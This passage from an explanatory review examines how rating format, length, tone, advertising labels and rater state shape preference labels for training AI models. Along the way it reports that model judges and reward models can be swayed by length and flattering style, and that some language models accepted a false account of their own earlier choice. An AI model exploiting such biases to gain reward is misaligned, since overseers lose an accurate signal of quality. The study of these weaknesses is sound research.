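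The majority is right about 93% of the time when *p* = 0.67, but only about 64% of the time when *p* = 0.542. The actual results were similar. Pooled choices put the higher level first in 83 to 97% of tasks and average rubric scores did so in 53 to 60%, depending on the two levels compared. The rank correlation also magnifies mistakes, because swapping two neighbouring levels out of three lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

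Pooling helps much less when a developer collects only three labels per pair. By the same calculation, a majority of three would be right about 75% of the time with pairwise choices and 56% with rubrics. The win rate is therefore the better measure of a single label's quality.

Pooling more rubric scores might not help. Yang and colleagues point out that the average score settles on whatever order the rubric produces, so if that order is wrong, scores from more lawyers will only confirm it. Their rubrics barely distinguished excellent answers from intermediate ones. Compared criterion by criterion, the two earned the same points 75% of the time, while the excellent answer earned more in 14% of comparisons and less in 10.5%. For instance, a criterion that awards a point for mentioning a clause gives the same credit to a thorough account as to a bare mention. Better rubrics might have done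 better, so the result doesn't show that rubrics in general work poorly.

The experiment compares adding up rubric points with making an overall choice, when the rater has seen the same three answers in both cases. A lawyer who used the rubric read all three answers to a task in succession, so by the time she scored the third, she knew two alternatives. The experiment therefore doesn't test separate evaluation, which would have required a group of lawyers who each scored only one answer per task.

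### When the weaker answer is longer

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A rater who knew no law but always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order much more often than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 more pairs. Each pair contained an excellent answer that the lawyer had judged before and a version of the intermediate answer rewritten by Claude. Claude had made this version longer than the excellent answer by as much as the original had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 600, the new version had about 1,400. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but they preferred it in 43.7% after the change.

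To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. Writing *L* for the effect of length and *Q* for everything else,

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. The excellent answer originally beat a coin flip by 20.3 percentage points, and length accounts for 13.3 of them, or about 66%. If the two answers had been equally long, lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

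Some of this may be good judgement. A longer legal answer can cover more exceptions, and Claude may have added useful analysis in the extra 800 words, which would make the "intermediate" answer better than its label. But the original pairs suggest that many lawyers used length as a shortcut. They chose the higher level 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest. If they had been responding to the extra material, a larger difference would probably have had more effect.

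The follow-up covered only pairwise choices, so it can't show whether the change would also have affected rubric scores. Rubric scores may have benefited from length too. Among 84 criteria that the researchers examined, most of those that matched one of the six qualities concerned completeness. The two formats therefore might not be equally good when length is controlled, even though the estimate of 57% for answers of equal length is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores.

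### Scores and choices that contradict each other

The lawyers never scored and compared the same answers, so the experiment can't show how often one format would have reversed the other's label. Bansal, Dang and Grover had measured this earlier in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), using 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the pairs and picked the better response or answered "equal". The researchers combined three workers' answers in each format, then checked whether the higher-scoring response was also the one people chose.

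Scores and pairwise choices gave different verdicts in 59% of pairs, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 60%. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats named opposite winners in 14% of pairs. Even so, they agreed only slightly more often than unrelated sets of answers would have. They matched in 41% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance given how often each format produced ties.

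The researchers asked some workers for their reasons. In one case, those who compared two responses chose the denser one, saw its density as a strength and found the other dull. Those who scored the responses marked the same one down for its density and for departing from the instructions.

Different people used each format, so part of the mismatch must come from differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by having the same 33 students use both formats. The study used 720 conversations from Anthropic's published preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two possible responses. The students rated single responses from 1 to 5. At a different time, they saw the same responses in pairs, in a new order, and said which was better, if either, and by how much.

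| Study | People in the two formats | Same verdict | A tie in one format only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Different | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same | 60% | 28% | 12% |

The students' scores matched their choices more often than the crowdworkers' did, although the studies also used different responses and scales. Students directly contradicted themselves almost as often as crowdworkers did, scoring one response higher but choosing the other about one time in eight.

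Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, but their data don't establish this because no student used the same format twice. People change some answers whenever they repeat a task, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the format. The choice of rater seems to matter at least as much as the format. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a student's preferences in the two formats agreed at 0.50, while two students using the same format agreed at only about 0.40.

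The study also found that pairs of students agreed about equally well when scoring responses and when choosing between them, which casts doubt on the common belief that choices are more reliable. But only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement in one format did so in the other, so a developer who discards "ambiguous" items would discard a different set depending on which format she used.

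Other researchers have found more agreement in comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, gives a likely reason, which is that experts use rating scales differently. Their average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and some gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and others 81%. Two experts can therefore agree about which picture is better and still give it different scores. Choosing between two pictures hides this difference. The experts' rankings were closer to one another when they compared pictures, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they judged the pictures more accurately.

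### Changing the view without changing the question

Raters who score responses usually see one at a time, while raters who choose between responses see two and answer a different question. In a smaller test, Bansal and colleagues kept the question the same by showing annotators two responses together but having them score each from 1 to 7, as other annotators had done for single responses. These scores implied a different order from the original scores in 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate of disagreement as between scores and choices.

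This suggests that seeing a second response matters more than switching from scoring to choosing. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also collected a second set of scores for single responses, since two such sets would also differ from each other.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) used a similar design with a more demanding task. Professional annotators marked translation errors, which are often hard to spot, one by one in the text. They saw either one translation or two side by side. When they saw two, they agreed with each other more and marked the same kinds of error more consistently across translations. Simply ranking two translations also increased agreement but produced more ties, so it missed some of the subtle differences that error marking picked up. A developer can therefore show raters an alternative and still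 ask for more than a choice between the two. The café rater, for example, could read responses A and B together and still mark the wrong takings figure in A.

### A reward model that wins on its own terms

The format can also determine which reward model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. Both sets of labels came from GPT-3.5, because there were too few human labels for training. The researchers then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 64 Alpaca responses to each new prompt. People compared these selections with responses from an older OpenAI model, using both formats.

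| How people judged the responses | Gain from the model trained on scores | Gain from the model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Single scores | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are in percentage points of win rate over a response that Alpaca wrote without any selection. The reward model trained on choices had twice the gain of the one trained on scores when people compared responses, but no lead when people scored them one at a time. A developer who both trains and tests an assistant with pairwise choices may therefore conclude that choices are the better training data, while one who uses scores throughout may see no reason to switch. Neither result shows which assistant users would endorse. The planted order in *JudgmentBench* avoids this circularity, but only for judging formats, because Yang and colleagues didn't train reward models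 on the two kinds of label.

### Model judges and distracting features

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge responses, and the case for pairwise comparison is weaker with these judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model judge would change its verdict if a response became more attractive without becoming better. The study used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges, and answers to 80 questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots.

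The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more ingratiating style. The rewriting model had to keep the facts the same, including any mistakes. When the judges compared answers side by side, they preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When they scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, this happened in about 9%. All three styles had similar effects, and large judge models were about as easy to sway as small ones.

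A crude scale could explain part of this, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same score seldom changes a ranking. On a set of answers that were equally good at following instructions, where a tie was the correct verdict, the judges gave identical scores 85 to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. To check that scores could also detect real faults, Tripathi and colleagues made some answers break one, two or all three of the formatting rules in the prompt, then made those answers more assertive. The judges' scores still identified the better answer about as often as before, but their comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules.

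The study tested no people, and its results may not hold for them. A model judge usually scores each answer with no memory of the last one, whereas a human rater's standards drift as she reads. A person who sees two answers side by side may also notice that they contain the same facts in a different tone, and so discount the tone. The formatting test also used a fault that is easy to recognise in a single answer, since anyone can check whether it has three paragraphs. By Hsee's account of evaluability, separate scores should work best for faults like this and worse for unsound business advice, where a flattering tone is easier to recognise than a missing calculation.

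In *JudgmentBench*, all eight model judges recovered the intended order of the legal answers more often by choosing between answers than by scoring them with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, chose the higher-level answer 89% of the time but gave it the higher score only 47% of the time. A preference for long answers could explain why this result seems to contradict Tripathi and colleagues. The higher-level answer was almost always longer, so a judge with that preference would look accurate on the legal tasks and easily distracted in the test with wordier answers.

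Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived labels from several small language models by measuring how predictable each model found the two responses. Agreement between the models was mostly above 0.8, far higher than agreement among the students, but the models matched the students' labels only moderately. Models with similar training can be influenced by the same irrelevant features, so a developer may mistake their agreement for evidence that the labels are reliable.

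Model judges also showed context effects, as they had with Liu and He's decoys. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank responses A and B with a third response, then replaced the third response with a fourth. The models reversed their order of A and B in 7 to 17% of cases, depending on the model and whether the changing response came first or last. Some of these reversals may be random error, and the experiment doesn't show whether human raters would be as sensitive to the change.

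### When comparison helps and when it misleads

Seeing two responses together makes every difference between them more noticeable, whether or not it matters, which could explain the results for both the lawyers and the model judges. Hsee described both the benefit (the evaluability hypothesis) and the drawback (distinction bias). In the original legal pairs, length and quality favoured the same answer, so noticing either one led a lawyer to the intended choice. In the rewritten pairs the two favoured different answers, and the same lawyers, using the same format, did slightly worse than chance. Tripathi and colleagues designed their distractions to mislead the judge from the start.

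Scoring seems to hide differences in both quality and style, which is a handicap unless the differences are trivial. Most legal answers received the same points on most rubric criteria, despite real differences in quality. The insensitivity was an advantage when answers differed only in style, because the model judges correctly gave them equal scores.

Whether a developer should ask for scores or choices therefore depends on the pairs she shows raters. If one response is both longer and better, comparison will produce cleaner labels, but they won't separate the effect of quality from that of length. For the legal pairs, a 70.3% preference puts the excellent answer 0.86 points ahead in a Bradley–Terry model. If the answers were equally long, the estimated 57% preference would put it only 0.28 points ahead. The remaining 0.58 points are associated with length, and an assistant trained on such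 labels could gain them by writing longer answers.

The café responses are a harder case because the better response is less pleasant to read. A rater who sees the flattering response A beside the blunt response C can notice both C's calculation and A's nicer tone. Comparing them will improve her label if she gives more weight to the calculation, but worsen it if she gives more weight to the tone. None of these experiments measured that trade-off in people, since Yang and colleagues did not vary tone independently of quality and Tripathi and colleagues used only models.

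### What planted quality can show about considered preference

A planted order of quality is useful only if the answers really differ in that order. Yang and colleagues had a lawyer with over 30 years' experience review their method, and had GPT-5.4 compare samples from neighbouring levels. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67. The researchers chose to keep the levels close so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy. Some answers labelled good may therefore be better than the ones labelled excellent that they are paired with, and a lawyer who prefers them is counted as mistaken.

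All six qualities rose and fell together across the levels, so lawyers also never faced the choices on which considered preferences are most likely to differ, such as between an answer that took a firm position and one that dealt carefully with ambiguity. The researchers later generated answers with mixed strengths, but only GPT-5.4 judged them. Every answer came from the same model, with the same format instructions, so even the lawyers who saw all three levels learned little about how a differently designed assistant might have handled the task.

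The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer 56% of the time, compared with 75% for the three lawyers with three years or less. With groups this small, the difference may be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers read less carefully, or that they have good reasons to prefer a shorter answer that a client will read. Under the planted standard, both would count as errors, even though a lawyer with good reasons would stand by her choice.

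An experimenter could tell these cases apart by returning to the pairs where a lawyer chose the lower-level answer, pointing out what the other answer contains, and asking which one she would now send to the client. If she switches, the original format probably failed to draw her attention to something she cares about. If she understands the difference and keeps her choice, the planted order is the wrong standard for her preference.

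## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the content

Raters can change their verdicts even when the responses stay the same. Researchers have moved a response from left to right, marked part of it as an advertisement, and told raters that they had picked the response they rejected. If a verdict then changes, the new presentation may be the cause, but the change isn't always a mistake. By the standard set out earlier, the change should count if the rater would accept its cause as a reason. Many raters would defend marking a response down because part of it was an advertisement, but few would defend choosing one because it was on the left.

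### Left and right

On average, the side of the screen a response appears on makes almost no difference to people's choices. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 online participants judge 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's published preference data. Three people judged each pair, with each response on a random side. They found no significant bias toward either side (*p* = 0.593). Their test statistic implies that the more popular side won about 50.5% of roughly 2,900 choices, and a sample of that size would probably have revealed a bias of three percentage points.

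*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result with nearly identical pairs, where raters had little else to base a choice on. Excluding ties, raters chose the left-hand response 50.8% of the time in one condition and 50.9% in the other.

An average this close to 50% could still hide some raters who favour the left and others who favour the right. Showing the same person each pair in both orders would reveal this, but Ai and colleagues did so only with eight language models. When they swapped the responses, the models failed to pick the same response again 31% of the time on average, and the most consistent model failed 24% of the time. Six of the eight leaned towards the second response. Randomising the order therefore seems to deal with the problem for people as a group, but a single verdict from a model judge may depend on the order of the responses.

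### A confident tone

Tone affects people far more than order does. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models everyday writing tasks, such as summarising news articles and answering how-to questions, with hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts online, checked the responses for several kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the task.

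| Style of response | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers found in cautious responses, but only about an eleventh as many in assertive responses. The exact figures are uncertain because the 300 responses were spread over five styles (two of which varied the complexity of the language), so each of the researchers' rates probably rests on only about 6 to 15 faulty responses. The researchers also knew what they were looking for.

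A bigger problem is that the models wrote new responses for each style, so the content changed along with the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues kept the facts the same when they rewrote answers in a more assertive style, but they tested only model judges, and a study of human raters would need to keep the facts the same too.

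Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some responses with the text unchanged but with a different prompt from the one the model had answered. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. People who dislike a response for one reason apparently expect it to have other faults too. The reverse could happen in the café example, where a rater who likes the warmth of response A may be more willing to believe its figure of £8,400.

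Whether a careful judge should ignore tone depends on what she is judging. Confidence would be evidence of accuracy if assistants sounded sure only when they were right. In this experiment, the assertive responses contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, so trusting a confident tone misled crowdworkers. But a rater may want reassurance for its own sake, like the user who panics before a presentation. She could defend a label that rewards a reassuring tone, but not a belief that the sums are right because A sounded sure of them.

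This makes a single overall score hard to interpret. In the same study, quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, but Hosking and colleagues point out that it is difficult to say whether confidence made responses seem better or good responses seemed more confident. In either case, a reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour confidence.

### An advertising label

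An advertising label gives the reader information about the text, so a rater who judges carefully may well respond to it. Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations, matched each with a short advertisement, and inserted it at one of four positions: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after the end. Raters compared every pair of positions. They saw each pair once with the advertisement unmarked and once with the word "Sponsored" in front of it, and answered six questions, including which version they preferred overall.

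The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. Its four position scores add up to 1, so a score of 0.25 for each would mean that raters did not favor any position.

| Position of the advertisement | Score without the label | Score with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

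Raters liked the advertisement best late in the answer when there was no label, and after the end of the answer when there was one. Ignoring ties, we estimate from the scores that 56% of raters would choose the late position over the end without the label, and 41% would with it. The 95% intervals for the two positions don't overlap in either condition.

The label's effect more likely comes from interrupting an answer that the advertisement would otherwise blend into than from telling raters that they were reading an advertisement. Most raters must have known that already, because even without the label the form asked them about "the advertisement" and an attention check required them to identify the sentence. Adding the label lowered the score for how naturally the text flowed from 0.380 to 0.244 for the late position. To separate the information from the interruption, an experimenter could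 add a marker that looks the same but reads "Note", and compare its effect with that of "Sponsored".

Ordinary users may learn more from a label than these raters did. Ai and colleagues cite a study of 179 people by Tang and colleagues, who found that users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's responses and sometimes preferred responses that didn't disclose them. A thumbs-up from such a user resembles the café rater's preference for A, since the user and the rater might each withdraw their approval if they learned one more fact.

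The experiment has other limits. Both responses in every pair contained an advertisement, so it measures where people want one and can't show how much a label lowers their opinion of the whole response. Each pair received only one judgement per condition, and the paper gives the number of annotators as 12 in one place and 30 to 32 in another. Still, the results suggest that raters could ignore one feature of the presentation while responding to another. The label moved their preferences by about 15 percentage points, while the side of the screen moved them by about one.

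### When raters defend the response they rejected

In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

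*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the trick with AI responses. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's data. After some choices, they saw the response they had picked alone on a new page and had to explain why they preferred it. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

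Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second response for giving "specific and accurate information" and repeated its claim about brightness.

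The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems for Wu's conclusion that people construct preferences as they answer and that labels therefore don't reflect stable inner states. Participants saw the swapped response by itself, after a short delay, on a page they had no reason to distrust, and they had to write something on the form. A participant who didn't remember which of two unfamiliar texts she had picked could reasonably have believed the page and described what was good about the text on it. She may still have had a reason for her original choice when she made it.

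The written explanations show that many participants remembered something. In 69 of the 200 trials, the explanation matched the response they had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. In 42 it matched the response shown, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 9% is a minimum for how often people noticed.

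Raters who remember a response did not necessarily choose it for its content, since people can be wrong about their reasons even when nobody has tricked them. Wu mentions an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason. The written reasons that some developers, such as NVIDIA, collect along with labels may therefore not explain the choices.

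A more direct test would show participants both responses after the swap and let them choose again. If they mostly returned to their first choice, that choice probably had some basis. If they now preferred the response they had defended, that would be much better evidence of a constructed preference. Johansson and his colleagues later found that people carried a swapped preference for faces into their next choices, but Wu didn't test this with AI responses. Wu's study also has a single author and only 50 participants, and language models did most of the classifying of explanations.

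Wu also ran a version on 15 language models, telling each that it had chosen the other response. Nine of the models almost never accepted this false claim while their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu kept the choice but removed the reasons, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, and one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This suggests that a record of the reasons makes a swap easier to catch. If people work in a similar way, the result would fit the weak-memory explanation.

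### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

The swaps didn't corrupt any labels, because each participant had clicked on a response before the page changed. To test the effect of unreliable labels, Wu flipped a random share of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and trained two small reward models on the result.

Wu measured the models in two ways on pairs with their original labels. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model gives the higher score to the response that the rater chose. The reward margin is how much higher that response scores on average. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and flipping 33% halved the larger model's. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

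The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of the difference. Suppose that raters choose the better response with probability *p*, and that someone then flips a share *s* of the labels at random. The recorded labels favour the better response with probability *p*′, where

$$p' - 0.5 = (1 - 2s)(p - 0.5)$$

As long as *s* is below one half, *p*′ stays on the same side of 50% as *p*, so with enough labels the better response still ranks higher and accuracy hardly drops. But its lead shrinks: flipping about 24% of the labels halves a 1-point lead, and flipping 15% halves a 3-point lead.

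A smaller margin does little harm by itself, because halving every score leaves the order of the responses unchanged. The greater danger is that a reward model trained on noisy labels puts some responses in the wrong order. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. With 30% flipped, it reversed 20%. Most of this change doesn't show up in accuracy, because reversals that correct mistakes offset those that introduce them. Some reversals would probably occur between any two training runs.

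When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the models trained on noisier labels picked worse ones, as judged by the model trained on the original labels. The scores they gave their picks still rose as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

Errors that cluster in close calls did much more damage. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. Wu argues that real raters are likely to be least reliable on close calls, which is plausible, but the supporting evidence comes from the model judges. How many human labels are no better than random is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by asking the same people again, with the same or reworded prompts.

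### What raters read before they choose

Raters can't remember text they haven't read. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text on the screen, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. This let the researchers record which parts each person read, in what order and for how long.

In 54% of trials, participants went back to text they had already read. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%, which looks more like checking a decision than reconsidering both responses. They also skipped more words in the rejected response (21.7 on average, compared with 15.6 in the chosen one), mostly towards the end.

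De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise a weak response early and stop reading. That saves time when the response is weak, but it is risky when the most important sentence comes last. If the blunt response C opened with a dull summary of the plan and put the rent calculation at the end, some raters would reject it after reading only the opening, even though they had been given both responses in full.

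Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they skipped text. Pairs of participants who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had read 57%. Going back and forth between the two responses was more common among participants who disagreed, so it may be a sign of a close call. Participants revealed the text with a mouse, which is slower than ordinary reading, so paid annotators at their usual screens may skip more or less than they did.

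### Raters under strain

The rater's state can also change while the responses stay the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of stressful work may shift what raters reward. They write the score of a response as *r*(*x*, *y* | *s*), where *s* is now the rater's state, so the same person can have different preferences in different states. The reward model learns from the average over all the states in which people gave labels.

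Strain may shift raters who share a workplace, a quota and a stream of upsetting material in the same direction. Their errors would then not cancel out over many labels, as random errors largely would. Suppose 45% of rested raters and 70% of exhausted ones prefer a flattering response to an alternative, and exhausted raters give 30% of the labels. The flattering response then gets 52.5% of the labels, although most rested raters prefer the alternative.

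So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present definitions, predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that less of it concerns people who compare responses. Preference datasets seldom record how long a rater had been working or what she had seen before. The pilot would look for signs of rater strain in the responses of publicly available models, such as immediate and intense emotional validation. Even if the pilot found such signs, they could have come from the prompts, the developer's instructions or raters who were well rested.

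Labels from identifiable raters would provide a better test. A developer could randomly assign the same pairs to the start or end of a shift and compare the choices. A rater would probably not accept her own exhaustion as a reason to prefer flattery in someone else's business advice, so a consistent difference would count as an error, just as a preference for the left side of the screen would.

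## What repeated ratings and user feedback already collected show

Few preference datasets contain repeated judgements, because developers usually ask each rater about a response only once. Without repeats, researchers can't tell a settled view from a passing impression. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether labels are preferences before combining them. They searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once.

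### Four explanations for an unstable rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories by what produced them. In each example in the table, one rater gave the same reply different scores on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop the rating or give it less weight |
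| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the task or wasn't paying attention | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 91 and 50 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

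The idea of a non-attitude comes from public opinion research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly random answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

The remedies differ because averaging several answers gives a developer a better estimate of a rater's preference only if she has one, even a wavering one. Otherwise, the average is a more precise number that doesn't measure any preference.

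Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating ratings can't detect every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own scores exactly, and a developer comparing the two raters would mistake their different readings of the word for a difference in values.

### The same reply with different scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people and collected 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose the topics and scored each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

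Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same participant had responded to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, which the researchers counted as inconsistent.

This figure overstates the problem. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but only 65 pairs also had identical replies. In the other 71, the participant was scoring different text, so she may have intended a gap of 15 points.

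The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 pairs of ratings with the same prompt, reply and model. The scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs because the scores differed, so estimating how often people contradict themselves would also require the number of identical replies that got similar scores.

They also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of her similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool, since in their appendix they count 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold and call 55% of them inconsistent. Participants held about six conversations each, too few to produce so many pairs by repeating themselves. The pairs more likely come from the opening turn of each conversation, in which up to four models replied to the same message. Four replies make six pairs,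 so 8,011 conversations would produce up to 48,066. If so, most of these "inconsistencies" are cases where a participant thought one model's reply was better than another's, which is what she was asked to judge.

#### Which other replies were on the screen

PRISM participants gave each reply its own score, but they did so in joint evaluation. In the opening turn they saw replies from up to four models, and the highest-scoring model continued the conversation, so the scores also worked as votes. A participant might give "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a very high score if the other models malfunctioned, and a much lower one if they greeted her more warmly. Her score could change with the other replies even if her ranking of greetings stayed the same. A fall from 100 to 10 seems too large for this explanation alone, but smaller changes could easily come from differences in the other replies.

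After the opening turn, participants saw two replies from the model they had chosen. The model generated them separately, but two short replies can be identical. Participants would then see both copies at once, so different scores would not measure change over time.

Some of the 44 pairs seem to come from a participant seeing two copies of the same reply and scoring only one carefully. One participant wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and the model answered that it was happy to have given some useful tips on investing. She scored this reply 100 and 50. She is unlikely to have typed the same sentence in two separate conversations about investing and received the same reply both times. Of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print, four include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which might mean that the participant was indifferent or never moved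 the slider. The greeting, however, has three scores, so it must have appeared on at least two screens.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 pairs as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. All 18 pairs about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. This pattern follows largely from how they classified the pairs, though they take it as a sign that the categories capture something real. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content of each pair, and they answered no for greetings. But a user who wants a warm assistant may well care how it greets them.

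PRISM contains another comparison that these problems don't affect. Before the conversations, participants said how important they found qualities such as factuality, creativity and fluency in general. After each conversation, they said how much the same qualities had mattered in their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two, and suggest that the topic, the models or the design of the task may have interfered. People's general statements about assistants may also fail to describe how they judge a particular reply, in which case a developer can't use one to check the other.

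### Harm ratings and the top of the scale

In the other dataset, people judged requests to an assistant rather than its replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody scored a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. Of the 673 pairs of scores, 240 (36%) were at least 15 points apart.

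Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis finds that only three of the seven pairs make the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt is worse than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Raters who scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher gave the answer that the paper treats as correct elsewhere. The 240 cases include 106 of these, and without them the rate falls from 36% to 20%.

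A stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the others. This gives 78 cases, or 12%.

Some of the "equivalent" prompts may also differ in ways that matter. For example, two prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, but one adds "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to respond to a similar reassurance in a prompt about self-injury, but not in the app prompt. Li and colleagues created the prompts by having a language model write 11 versions of each original request, one for each level from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. So if two similar prompts came from the same request, the model wrote them to differ in harm.

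Even so, a few contradictions are too large to explain this way. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a nearly identical one. She may have misread one of them or responded to its more technical wording, but she almost certainly didn't consider either request completely harmless.

#### When a harsh rater looks consistent

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For this claim, Ghafouri and colleagues use a different measure of inconsistency. They group the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculate for each rater

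$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random}}$$

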